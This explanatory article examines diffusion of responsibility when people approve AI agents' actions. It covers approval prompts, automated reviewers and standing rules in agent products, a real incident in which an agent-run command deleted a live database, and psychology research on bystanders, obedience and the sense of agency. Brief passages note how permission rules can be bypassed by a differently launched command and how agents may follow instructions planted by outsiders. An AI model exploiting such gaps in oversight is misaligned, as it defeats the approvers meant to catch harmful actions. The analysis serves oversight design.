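# Diffusion of responsibility between AI agents and the humans who approve their actions

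## What is an approval prompt, and what kinds of responsibility are at stake?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as running commands on a computer, sending messages or buying things, whereas a simple chatbot only writes answers. Many agents stop before some of these actions and ask a person to allow or refuse them. This request is called an approval prompt, and the person who answers it is the approver.

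In social psychology, diffusion of responsibility means that people feel less responsible for an act when others share in it or could act instead. An approval prompt similarly divides responsibility between a person and a machine. The agent chooses the action and carries it out, and the person clicks to approve it. If the action does harm, the approver can point out that the agent chose it, and the company that built the agent can point out that the approver agreed.

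### One approval, step by step

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a programmer's machine. The language model inside it cannot run anything by itself. It produces a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command", and the program around the model determines what happens next. In what Anthropic calls Manual mode, that program holds most commands back and shows the user a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and a question about whether to proceed.

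The user can allow the command once, or allow it and stop further prompts about similar commands. The second option saves a rule that also applies to later sessions on the same project. Some prompts let her allow the command and have an automated reviewer handle approvals for the rest of the session. She can also refuse the command, with or without a comment. If she comments, the model receives the comment as the reason and the agent continues working; otherwise, the refusal normally stops the agent. The surrounding program enforces the permission rules regardless of the model's instructions, so the pause does not depend on the model's compliance.

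Suppose an engineer is using an AI agent to move a company's website to a new cloud setup. They work with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud servers and databases and keeps a "state file" listing everything it manages. A colleague who set up the engineer's new laptop forgot to copy that file, so Terraform has no record of the existing site, and the agent builds a second copy of much of it. The engineer notices, finds an archive containing the old state file, and asks the agent to use it to remove the duplicates. The agent unpacks the archive into the working folder and proposes the command `terraform destroy`. The approval prompt shows the command with the description "Remove duplicate resources", and the engineer allows it once. But the state file now in the folder lists the live site, so the command deletes the live database and the automatic backups attached to it.

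The prompt didn't mention a live database. She could have found out by first having Terraform list what the destroy command would remove, but that would have taken a few minutes, and the description matched what she had asked for.

Something close to this happened in early 2026 to Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course website DataTalks.Club. Fortune (2026) reported that a small setup mistake on a new laptop left the automation unable to tell the real system from what was safe to delete. The OECD's record of the incident is titled *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). Recovery depended on a hidden copy that the cloud provider had kept, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* Grigorev approved the destroy command, but a mode that skips permission prompts also played a part, so his case is less clear-cut than the engineer's and is not a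 clean test of what a prompt can do.

### Other ways to keep a person in control

A prompt before each action is one of several arrangements, and products usually combine them. One example is Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released as a research preview in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the model asked for confirmation before steps that changed something in the world, such as placing an order or sending an email. On some sensitive sites, including email, a watch mode paused the agent whenever the user went idle or left the page. The model refused certain tasks outright, including banking transactions. OpenAI explained at the launch that when a site required a password or payment details, the user took over the browser to enter them, and Operator took no screenshots of what the user entered.

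OpenAI also measured how well the confirmations worked. Without safeguards, the model made 13 troublesome mistakes on 100 typical requests. Five were hard to undo or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI reported that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. On a separate set of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it, but the user still had to notice an error, such as a wrong address, and say no. In the other 8%, the model didn't ask. This could happen because Operator relied on the model's training to make it ask, whereas in Claude Code the surrounding software pauses for approval.

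Companies can build their own agents on Amazon Bedrock, which offers two versions of the pause. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes both in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. With "user confirmation", the agent stops before running a particular function, and the company's application shows the user the function's name and inputs and asks for a yes or no. With "return of control", the agent hands the function call to the application, which can show it to a person, check it automatically, change the inputs or drop it. The company that wrote the application therefore decides whether any human sees a request sent through return of control.

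The person can also decide earlier, through plan approval. The agent studies the task and proposes a plan, which the person accepts or rejects as a whole before work starts. Claude Code has a plan mode that works this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, one of the options approves the plan and also passes later actions to an automated reviewer. In the database example, the plan would have read something like "remove the duplicates", which would have looked fine to the person approving it.

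Standing rules move the decision even earlier. They allow a whole class of actions, forbid it, or require a prompt for it. In Claude Code, rules that forbid an action override rules that require a prompt, which in turn override rules that allow it. A rule against `terraform destroy`, written weeks before, would have blocked the command without anyone having to spot the danger. But such rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same program launched in a different form. AWS calls rules that allow actions "persistent trust grants" and notes that they shift human judgement from the moment of action to the moment of granting. It advises companies never to issue one that covers every operation of a given type.

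In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that setting rules in advance is itself a form of oversight. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she had to approve every reply, she would lose most of the time the agent was meant to save her. They propose that she instead write down the agent's rules and when it must check with her, then inspect the results and revise her instructions.

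In the remaining arrangement, a second model acts as an automated reviewer, allowing or blocking the agent's individual actions in the person's place. This is the default mode for interactive terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code, so an engineer who had changed no settings might never have seen the prompt in the example.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

Whether the engineer was responsible for the lost database depends on what "responsible" means. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility, which *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* (Boxer, 2014) lists as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. A slightly different list is more useful for approval prompts.

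| Sense | The question | The engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | Did her act help bring it about? | Yes. Without her approval the command would not have run. |
| Feeling responsible | Does she experience the loss as her own doing and hers to answer for? | It could go either way, and only she can report it. |
| Being morally responsible | Is it fair to hold her responsible, given what she knew and controlled? | Open to argument. She could have checked, but the prompt described something harmless. |
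| Being blamed | Do other people hold it against her? | Quite likely, if her name stands beside the command in a log. |
| Being liable | Does the law require her to pay or otherwise answer for it? | It depends on the contract and the country. Her employer may owe the customers instead. |

Hart's four senses of responsibility don't include felt responsibility or blame, which are facts about what people feel and do that psychologists can measure. Moral responsibility is a judgement about what is fair, so a survey can't settle it. Hart's other two senses, role and capacity, give reasons for that judgement. The role of approver gives someone a duty to look at what she is approving, but it is unfair to expect much of her if she could not have understood it.

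Small changes to the example show that the five kinds of responsibility don't always occur together. If the prompt had named the wrong database and she had no means of checking, she would still have helped cause the deletion, but it would be hard to call her morally responsible for it. If the command was clear but she approved it without reading because it was her fortieth prompt of the morning, she would bear considerable moral responsibility, even if she felt that the agent did it. Her manager, who sees only the log, might blame her equally in both cases.

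*Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022), a study of AI advice to doctors, distinguishes causal, moral and legal responsibility and describes how German hospitals divide legal responsibility. The head physician is responsible for the department and the hospital's management for staff and equipment, while a patient may still sue the treating doctor personally. Several people can therefore be liable for one bad outcome on different grounds, including people who never used the system themselves.

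Accounts of the Grigorev case also differ on responsibility. According to Rootly, Grigorev does not blame the agent for running a command he had approved. The OECD record, in an AI-generated summary, attributes the loss to overreliance and insufficient safeguards, which extends responsibility well beyond his decision.

### Diffusion, displacement and the responsibility gap

*Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) describes two of the ways people come to feel less responsible than they are. In displacement of responsibility, a person sees the act as dictated by others, typically an authority that accepts responsibility for the consequences. In diffusion of responsibility, a person feels less responsible because others share in the act. This happens when a group divides a harmful job into pieces that each look harmless,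 decides together, or acts together. The ethics teaching site Ethics Unwrapped gives an example of each. A company that says regulations "forced us to hide our violations" is displacing responsibility, while someone who says "We all said OK" is diffusing it.

The engineer could displace responsibility by saying "The agent told me this was the way to remove the duplicates", or diffuse it by saying "My colleague forgot the file, the agent picked the command, and I only said yes". The two may be hard to separate. Bandura and colleagues gave 799 schoolchildren near Rome a questionnaire with four items for each of eight such mechanisms, and the answers yielded one general factor, with no separate factor for displacement or diffusion. Displacement also fits an approval prompt a little awkwardly, because in the classic cases a subordinate obeys an authority's order, whereas here the person is formally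 the authority and the agent is the one asking.

A responsibility gap, by contrast, is a harm for which nobody had enough control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that learning machines would behave in ways no human could predict or control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to agents. The developer cannot foresee what the agent will do for a given user, and neither can the user who wrote the instructions, since the agent may make errors or follow hidden instructions planted by an outsider.

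Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the gap in culpability, where nobody can fairly take the blame, is only part of the problem. They also describe gaps in explanation, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis or a public agency cannot account to citizens for a decision. They add a gap in what they call active responsibility, where the people around a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm. An approver who has stopped reading the prompts is a fair example of this last gap, even if she is plainly to blame for any harm that follows.

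Diffusion and displacement concern how responsible people feel, while a gap concerns whether they can fairly be held responsible. Either can occur without the other. The engineer who approved her fortieth prompt without reading it may feel almost no responsibility, but there is no gap, because she had the information and ignored it. The engineer whose prompt showed the wrong database may feel guilty for a week, even though nobody could fairly blame her.

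The vocabulary is not uniform. Bleher and Braun use "diffusion" for a situation in which there are many candidates for responsibility and no settled way to choose among them. On their view, a responsibility gap results when institutions manage that situation badly, and it is avoidable. They cite a comparison often used by sceptics about such gaps, that owners answer for the damage their pets do even though they do not control the animal's every move. The comparison works better for liability than for moral responsibility, since a law can make owners pay even if nobody thinks they did wrong.

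### Stopping harm and having someone to answer for it

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, set out OpenAI's early thinking on agents. Its main reason for having agents ask a person before acting was to prevent harm. Some decisions, such as a large payment that nobody can reverse, matter too much to delegate if there is even a small chance of a mistake. The paper also warned that approval might fail if users lack the context to understand what they are approving, or have so many prompts that they must answer each one quickly. It left open whether minimum review times might keep approval from becoming a rubber stamp.

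The second reason, given in a footnote, is that a human in the loop can also serve to assign liability. In an example from the paper's introduction, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have built a more reliable model, the company that deployed it could have required approval, the user could have declined to hand over purchasing power, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can blame the others, and in the worst case the responsibility falls on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the outcome. Shavit and colleagues therefore wanted at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it.

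On that reasoning, the two aims support each other, because people who will have to answer for a harm take more care. But this works only if the person who answers for the harm could have done something to prevent it. AWS lists both aims, saying that reviewers should get enough context to make an informed decision and that the system should log each decision with the reviewer's identity and the time. The second aim is far easier to achieve, because the system records the reviewer's name even if the review took only two seconds, though the timestamps might reveal that.

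*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on agents in small and medium-sized companies, warns against turning employees into "liability buffers for poorly designed systems", who are formally responsible but have no real power. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on people working with robot swarms in emergencies, raises the same concern about people who supervise in name only. Having such supervisors closes none of the gaps, and requiring them may shift responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff.

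The engineer's prompt created a record of who approved the deletion but did not prevent it. An automated reviewer might have blocked the command and saved the database without any person being recorded as making the decision. If it had let the command through, the company would have lost the same data and had no human approver to ask about it.

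## Why do people feel less responsible when others share in an act?

The engineer who says "my colleague forgot the file, the agent picked the command, and I only said yes" is dividing responsibility for one deletion among three parties. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s, mostly by watching what people do when someone else could help, shares the work or gives the orders. Nearly all the classic experiments involved only humans, and few participants had a job much like approving an agent's actions.

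### Bystanders in an emergency

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York. The New York Times reported that 38 neighbours had watched and done nothing, an account that later proved badly exaggerated. Commentators blamed apathy and the coldness of city life, but John Darley and Bibb Latané suspected that each neighbour had held back because the others were there.

To test this, Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had each student sit alone in a small room and talk with others over an intercom about problems at college. Unknown to the student, the other voices were all recordings. In one, a young man mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, begged for help, choked and went quiet. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out how anyone else was responding.

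| Others the student believed were listening | Students | Went for help before the victim's voice cut out | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

In Darley and Latané's experiment, every student who believed she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but 38% of those in the largest groups never did. Yet many of these students had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding whether to help. With others listening, each student bore less of the duty to help and less of the blame for not helping, and could suppose that somebody else had already gone. The students said the other listeners had not affected what they did, so people may not be reliable judges of whether company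 affects them.

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled the research of the following decades, covering more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average, but the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In one of Fischer's earlier experiments, as the British Psychological Society reported, participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. A likely reason is that obvious danger leaves less doubt about whether anyone needs to act.

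Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. They reported in 2020 that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and that someone was more likely to step in when more bystanders were present.

This can be reconciled with the seizure experiment. If each of *n* bystanders helps with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of them helps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 1968 figures for the end of the seizure give 85% for one bystander, 86% for two and 84% for five, so the extra people almost exactly make up for each person's greater reluctance. In the first minute, however, the victim was worse off with five listeners than with one. Diffusion of responsibility can therefore be strong in each individual while the victim remains likely to get help, provided that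 several people really could act.

### Less effort on shared work

People also tend to work less hard when they pool their efforts, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. In 1979 Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked blindfolded students wearing headphones to shout as loudly as they could. Students who believed that five others were shouting with them made about three quarters as much noise as they did alone. Nobody else was shouting, so poor coordination could not explain the drop.

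Steven Karau and Williams pooled 78 such studies in 1993 and found the same tendency across many kinds of task. They argued that people try hard when they expect their own effort to affect a result they care about, and that sharing the work weakens this expectation. People loafed more when nobody could assess what each person had contributed, when the task meant little to them, when they expected their co-workers to do well, and when their own contribution duplicated someone else's. They loafed less among friends than among strangers. On a task that mattered to them, people who expected a co-worker to do badly sometimes worked harder than they would have alone.

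### Milgram's obedience experiments

Unlike bystanders and loafers, the people Stanley Milgram studied believed they were actively harming someone, on another person's orders. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he recruited 40 men from around New Haven for what he presented as research on memory. Each man was the "teacher" and read word pairs to a "learner", an actor strapped to a chair in the next room. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to give the learner an electric shock, 15 volts stronger each time, up to 450. The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 he made no further sound.

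If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". No teacher stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 continued to the last switch. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the result, and none expected more than three people in a hundred to go that far.

Participants in Milgram's obedience experiments did not seem to want to hurt anyone. *The Perils of Obedience* describes a version in which participants acting as teachers chose the shock level themselves. Their average was below 60 volts, and 38 of the 40 never went past 150, where the learner first protested loudly. Milgram thought people gave stronger shocks under orders because a person under authority comes to see himself as an instrument for carrying out someone else's wishes. He later called this the agentic state. A person in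 this state still feels responsible to the authority for doing the job well, but no longer feels responsible for what the job does to the victim. Many participants told Milgram they would not have given the shocks if it had been up to them.

One man, whom Milgram calls Fred Prozi, stopped at 180 volts and asked who would take responsibility if anything happened to the learner. The experimenter said he would. At 375 volts Prozi asked again, got the same answer, and went on to 450. This is almost exactly what Bandura and colleagues later called displacement of responsibility, with an authority who openly accepts the consequences.

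### Helping and passing on orders

Another of Milgram's variations is closer to the division of labour between an approver and an agent. The participant only read the word test, while another person gave the shocks. Of 40 participants, 37 stayed to the end, and they excused themselves by saying the man at the switch was responsible. Physical distance from the learner had a similar effect. Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions*, a textbook table, lists full obedience at 92.5% for this variation, 65% when the participant gave the shocks to a learner in another room, and 40% when both sat in the same room.

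In 1974, Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann compared two roles in a chain of command, using Australian students. Some participants passed on the experimenter's order to give a shock, and others received the order and pressed the switch. Of those who passed it on, 54% continued to the end, compared with 28% of those who carried it out. The comparison is cleaner than Milgram's because both roles were necessary for every shock. In Milgram's variation, the participant who read out the test might reasonably have thought that the shocks weren't part of his job.

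Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, also measured how responsible people felt for orders they sent. Their 48 participants sent orders to someone who could give another participant a real, mildly painful shock, and they earned a little money for each shock. Participants rated their responsibility for the outcome at 76% on average when they chose the order themselves, and at 56% when they only relayed the experimenter's order. Ten of them refused to pass on some of the orders to shock, so relaying orders did not make everyone passive. Among participants who could decide freely, those who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks. That is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to think that felt responsibility affects what people do as well as how they describe it later.

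The Milgram variations were small, usually with 40 people each. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% obeyed to the end. An indirect relation between teacher and learner was one of eight factors that affected the obedience rate. Others included how directive the experimenter was, how far away he was, and whether other people urged the teacher to disobey.

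### Did participants give up responsibility or believe in the cause?

Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher reject the agentic state. In their account, called engaged followership, participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and thought the science worthwhile. In their view, a participant who continues has sided with the experimenter rather than handed over responsibility, and he stops when he comes to identify more with the learner.

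In *Working Toward the Experimenter*, Reicher, Haslam and Joanne Smith asked raters how far each of 15 Milgram variations would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter or with the learner. More of Milgram's participants had obeyed in the variations where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter. This evidence is indirect, because the raters were guessing about other people's feelings. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) measured identification directly in 14 professional actors who took part, in character, in a restaged version of the experiment. Those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks, though the sample was very small.

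Participants' responses to the prods are also evidence against the agentic state. If people were simply obeying orders, the most order-like prod should have been the most effective, but in the restaging, nearly every participant who heard "You have no other choice" refused to continue. The problem with this comparison is that the experimenter used that prod, the fourth, only on people who had already resisted the first three. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this problem in a 2014 study by giving separate sets of participants a single prod each, in a milder task where they had to apply unpleasant adjectives to increasingly pleasant groups. Appeals to the needs of the research kept more people going than direct orders did.

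Participants also seem to have kept caring about the learner. Milgram noticed that some touched the switches gingerly or gave the briefest shock they could. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, participants stressed the correct word when they read out the options, apparently to help the learner avoid the next shock. Those who identified more with the science helped more. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) expected people who had first taught the learner to obey less than people who only tested him, and their results partly supported this. Of the 40 who only tested him, 36 pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts.

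Some evidence still supports the agentic state. Participants did ask who was responsible, some were visibly relieved by the answer, and those further from the switch blamed the person nearer to it. Engaged followership better explains why obedience varied so much between set-ups. The two explanations can both be true, because someone who believes in a project may also be glad to hear that another person will take responsibility for it. Milgram's own reports also need to be read with some caution. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique that draws on archival research, accepts that his studies demonstrate the influence of situations, but argues that he reported them selectively to support a bleak view of human nature.

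### Measuring the feeling of control

People who have just hurt someone have a motive to say they were following orders, so participants' own accounts may be excuses. In 2016 Emilie Caspar and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the experience of causing and controlling an action and its effects. When people press a key and hear a tone a fraction of a second later, they judge the gap to be shorter if they moved voluntarily than if, say, a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger move. Researchers call this effect temporal or intentional binding, and they interpret a shorter estimate as a stronger sense of agency.

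In the 2016 experiments, participants could earn money by pressing a key that gave another participant a painful shock or a fine. Sometimes they chose freely and sometimes the experimenter told them what to do. In one experiment, participants estimated the time between the key press and the tone that followed it at an average of 367 milliseconds when they chose and 426 under orders. They also said they felt less responsible under orders, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone.

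Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) asked in *Only giving orders?* whether people who give orders gain the agency that those who follow them lose. Women took part in groups of three, taking turns as commander, agent (here the human who pressed the key) and victim. The actual gap between the key press and the tone that followed was 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, with an average of 500.

| The participant's part | Felt responsibility | Estimated gap |
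|---|---|---|
| Chose and pressed the key | 89% | 437 ms |
| Pressed the key under orders | 41% | 487 ms |
| Gave the order | 82% | 477 ms |
| Watched someone else choose and press | Not given | 475 ms |

Commanders said they felt about as responsible as people who had acted for themselves, but their time estimates were no different from those of someone watching. On this measure, nobody in the chain had a full sense of agency. The commanders had only spoken, while the agents had moved a finger, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which commanders sent their orders by pressing a key. Their time estimates still showed no gain in agency when the other person had to obey, though they rated their responsibility at 90%.

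How much this proves depends on what the time estimates measure, which is in doubt. Binding may reflect a belief that one event caused another, regardless of who acted. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues reported in 2019 that people showed it when they merely watched a virtual hand press a button. *Social Agency as a continuum* (Silver, Tatler and colleagues, 2020) points out that studies disagree on whether binding correlates with people's reports of their own agency, and that an estimate of the whole gap can't show whether the perceived time of the action or of its effect has shifted. The differences are also small, around a twentieth of a second.

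Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders say they feel responsible because they know they ought to. But commanders may equally well feel responsible, and the time estimates may reflect something more basic about performing an act oneself. The two measures agree for people under orders, so their reported loss of responsibility is less likely to be only an excuse.

### Acting beside someone who does nothing

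Acting alongside someone else can lower people's sense of agency even when nobody gives orders and nobody suffers. In *Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018), participants watched a balloon inflate towards a pin and could press a button to stop it. They lost up to 30 points if they stopped it and 80 to 99 if it burst. In half the rounds, a co-player could stop the balloon instead, and the participant lost nothing if the co-player did so. The co-player was a computer program, but participants believed it was another volunteer they had met.

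The researchers looked only at rounds in which the participant had stopped the balloon, so it was clear that the co-player had not acted. Participants still felt less control over the result than when they played alone, by about half a point on an eight-point scale. They also felt less control when they lost more points, but the co-player's presence made the same difference whether the loss was large or small. This counts against the idea that people used the co-player as an excuse for bad results. Over the whole game, they lost fewer points with the co-player than without.

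Beyer and colleagues think that wondering what the other person will do makes it harder to decide when to act, and that a harder decision feels less like one's own. Brain scans partly supported this. A region linked to thinking about other minds was more active when the co-player was present and when participants felt less control, but a statistical test did not show that its activity explained the effect. In a gambling task in *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, people also felt less responsible when they decided as part of a team. They claimed more responsibility for good results than for bad ones, but the difference was about the same whether they decided alone or in a team.

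Silver and colleagues conclude from their review that close cooperation strengthens the sense of agency, because each person may feel that "we" are acting, as when two people move a sofa. The leader of a cooperative task can even feel some agency over what a subordinate does. This seems to conflict with the result for Caspar's commanders, though ordering someone to hurt a third person is hardly cooperation in the ordinary sense.

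### Does any of this apply to an approver?

The roles in these experiments differ from an approver's, and in Milgram's baseline they are close to the reverse.

| Situation | Who chose the act | What the participant did | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram's baseline | Experimenter | Obeyed | Participant |
| Milgram's word-test variation | Experimenter | Read out the test | Another person |
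| Kilham and Mann's relay | Experimenter | Passed on the order | Another person |
| Caspar's commanders | Participant | Gave the order | Another person |
| Approval prompt | AI agent | Allows or refuses | AI agent |

The engineer formally has authority over the agent. Nobody tells her that they will take responsibility, as the experimenter told Prozi, and the approval prompt, if anything, makes her responsible. The agentic state is therefore a poor explanation for careless approvals, and Milgram's 65% can't be used to estimate how often people will approve something harmful. The agentic state could still apply when a person has authority over her, such as a manager who has told her to finish the migration today and trust the agent.

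Engaged followership applies more easily here because it doesn't require an order. The engineer wants the duplicates gone and sees the agent as working towards the same end, so she has a reason to approve that doesn't depend on submission. On this account, she would be more careful if she could picture the people who would lose their data. This is a prediction rather than a finding, because nobody in Haslam and Reicher's studies was approving a proposal.

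The findings about distance carry over better. The approver doesn't carry out the deletion and can't see the customers it will harm. Kilham and Mann's relays were similarly removed from the act and its victim, and nearly twice as many of them continued to the end. But they were also under orders, which probably contributed. An approver who is free to refuse should feel more responsible than a relay, and the gap between 76% and 56% in the 2022 study suggests this.

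Caspar's commanders are free in that sense, but they choose the act from the start, whereas an approver responds to a choice the AI agent has already made. The nearest match is a condition in Caspar's second experiment in which the commander's instruction appeared on a screen and the person in the agent role was free to follow it or not. Much like approvers, these participants had the final say on someone else's proposal. They rated their own responsibility at 83%, while the commanders who had made the proposal rated theirs at 42%. This is fairly reassuring about approvers, because the people who made the decision still felt responsible even though someone else had proposed it.

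Their behaviour was less reassuring. They gave an average of 36 shocks in 60 rounds, against 29 for people in the first experiment, who chose without any proposal. Caspar and colleagues suspect that they gave more because the victim in this version couldn't tell whether they or the commander had decided on a shock. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two groups were made up of different people. If the suspicion is right, a log that shows who approved what should help by removing that anonymity. Unlike approvers, though, these participants delivered the shocks themselves.

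Beyer's result may also apply to approvers, if they wonder what the agent is about to do the way players wondered about each other. But the effect was small, and all the participants had been told that the other player was a person, so the study can't show whether a machine would have the same effect. Experiments with machine partners give mixed results. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) report in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* that automation often lowers people's sense of control, but some kinds of computer assistance raise it.

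Whether the bystander research applies depends on who else might catch the mistake. An engineer who is the only person to see an approval prompt resembles the students who believed they were alone with the victim, all of whom eventually went for help. But those students could hear that something was wrong, while a prompt like "Remove duplicate resources" sounds like routine work. The engineer may also assume that the agent has checked, that an automated reviewer will step in, or that a colleague will look at the result. If those other checks don't exist, or rely on her in turn, they can't make up for her inattention. Adding a second human approver may help less than expected, because each approver can rely on the other.

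Social loafing probably transfers best to people approving an agent's actions, because it needs neither an emergency nor an authority. Karau and Williams found that it gets worse under conditions that approvers often face. The prompts are dull, the agent is usually right, and reading the command feels like repeating work the agent has already done. Loafing also gets worse when nobody can assess each person's contribution, and logs help only a little with this because they show that the engineer approved the command but not whether she read it.

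## Do people feel less responsible for what a machine does with their approval?

Researchers have studied people who supervise drones, check a robot's work and share decisions with computers. Most of these experiments predate AI agents, but some of the tasks resemble an approver's job much more than giving electric shocks does.

### Accepting the only option

The closest evidence on this question comes from an experiment in which people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people each watched ten short videos of flights that ran into a problem, such as bad weather. Each video then stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, which left six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

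People with one option were in much the same position as an approver, since the AI had selected an action and they could accept or reject it. On the first nine flights, the AI always left a safe action available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure. Participants then rated their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

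People with one option felt less responsible than each of the other groups. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had been less able to foresee or understand it. People with two, four and six options did not differ in how responsible they felt. As the AI took over more of the choice, felt responsibility therefore dropped only when no alternative remained. The sense of agency may behave differently. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment in which it was strongest with many alternatives, weaker with a medium number and weakest with one.

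Nobody could have prevented the drone's crash on the tenth flight, but people with two options felt more responsible for it than people with one, apparently because they seemed to have had a choice. If this carries over to approval prompts, a company could make approvers feel more responsible by showing them two versions of every command, even if both were harmful. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

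The one-option group also decided faster and more accurately, but they only had to accept the one action on offer, which was the right one, so their accuracy isn't evidence of good judgement. Cutting the options from six to two brought no detectable improvement.

Refusals were rare in every group, with 50 in 2,800 decisions according to the results section and 44 according to the discussion, both under 2%. The one-option group made 22 of the 50, about 3% of its own decisions. These figures are a poor guide to how often approvers would refuse an agent, because rejecting every action left the drone in trouble, whereas an engineer who refuses `terraform destroy` usually loses only a little time.

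It is unclear whether the one-option group held anyone else more responsible. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI system and its developer did not differ between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one option and people with six in their ratings of the system, and none for the developer. If the abstract is right, people felt less responsible without holding the machine more responsible, contrary to what displacement of responsibility would predict.

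The study has the usual limits of a simulation. The participants were online volunteers who probably had little experience with drones, and a crash had no real consequences for them. They also had not chosen the AI or given it a task. The engineer in the database example had done both, and she could have refused the command and told the agent what to do instead, so she might feel more responsible than the one-option group.

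### Looking without noticing

Even an approver who feels fully responsible may not check well. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to search images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student uncovered and for how long.

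One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks on the defects. The researchers had staged the inspection, but none of the students expressed doubts. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images but missed 5 of the 24 in the last 80.

Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone. Yet both groups spent about the same time on each image and uncovered roughly nine tenths of it. Both also said they had tried hard, done a good job and felt responsible for the task, with no significant differences between them.

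Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked at the defects without fully taking them in. They cite similar findings from aviation, where most pilots in one study looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. When two humans check the same items in turn, the drop in attention can be easier to see. In an earlier experiment on chemical products, people who followed an almost faultless first checker gradually checked less often, and missed more defects than people working alone.

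Social loafing is one explanation, but the students working with the robot may just have learned not to expect unmarked defects. By the last part of the experiment, they had seen 240 images without one, whereas those working alone had had 72 defects to find. An approver who sees a long run of harmless prompts likewise learns not to expect a dangerous command, and she could become less likely to notice one even if she tries just as hard.

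This is one small experiment. The difference in defects found is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which the researchers' prediction arguably justifies. The finding on responsibility is weaker, because it rests on a single question and 42 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. The question was also about the task as a whole, and students answered it without knowing what they had missed, whereas Faas's participants had just watched their drone crash.

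Still, the two studies together give some reason to treat felt responsibility and attention as separate. The circuit-board students missed more defects while feeling about as responsible as before, and the one-option group in the drone study felt less responsible but got better results. An engineer could sincerely say she took the migration seriously and read every command, and still have missed that one of them would delete the live site.

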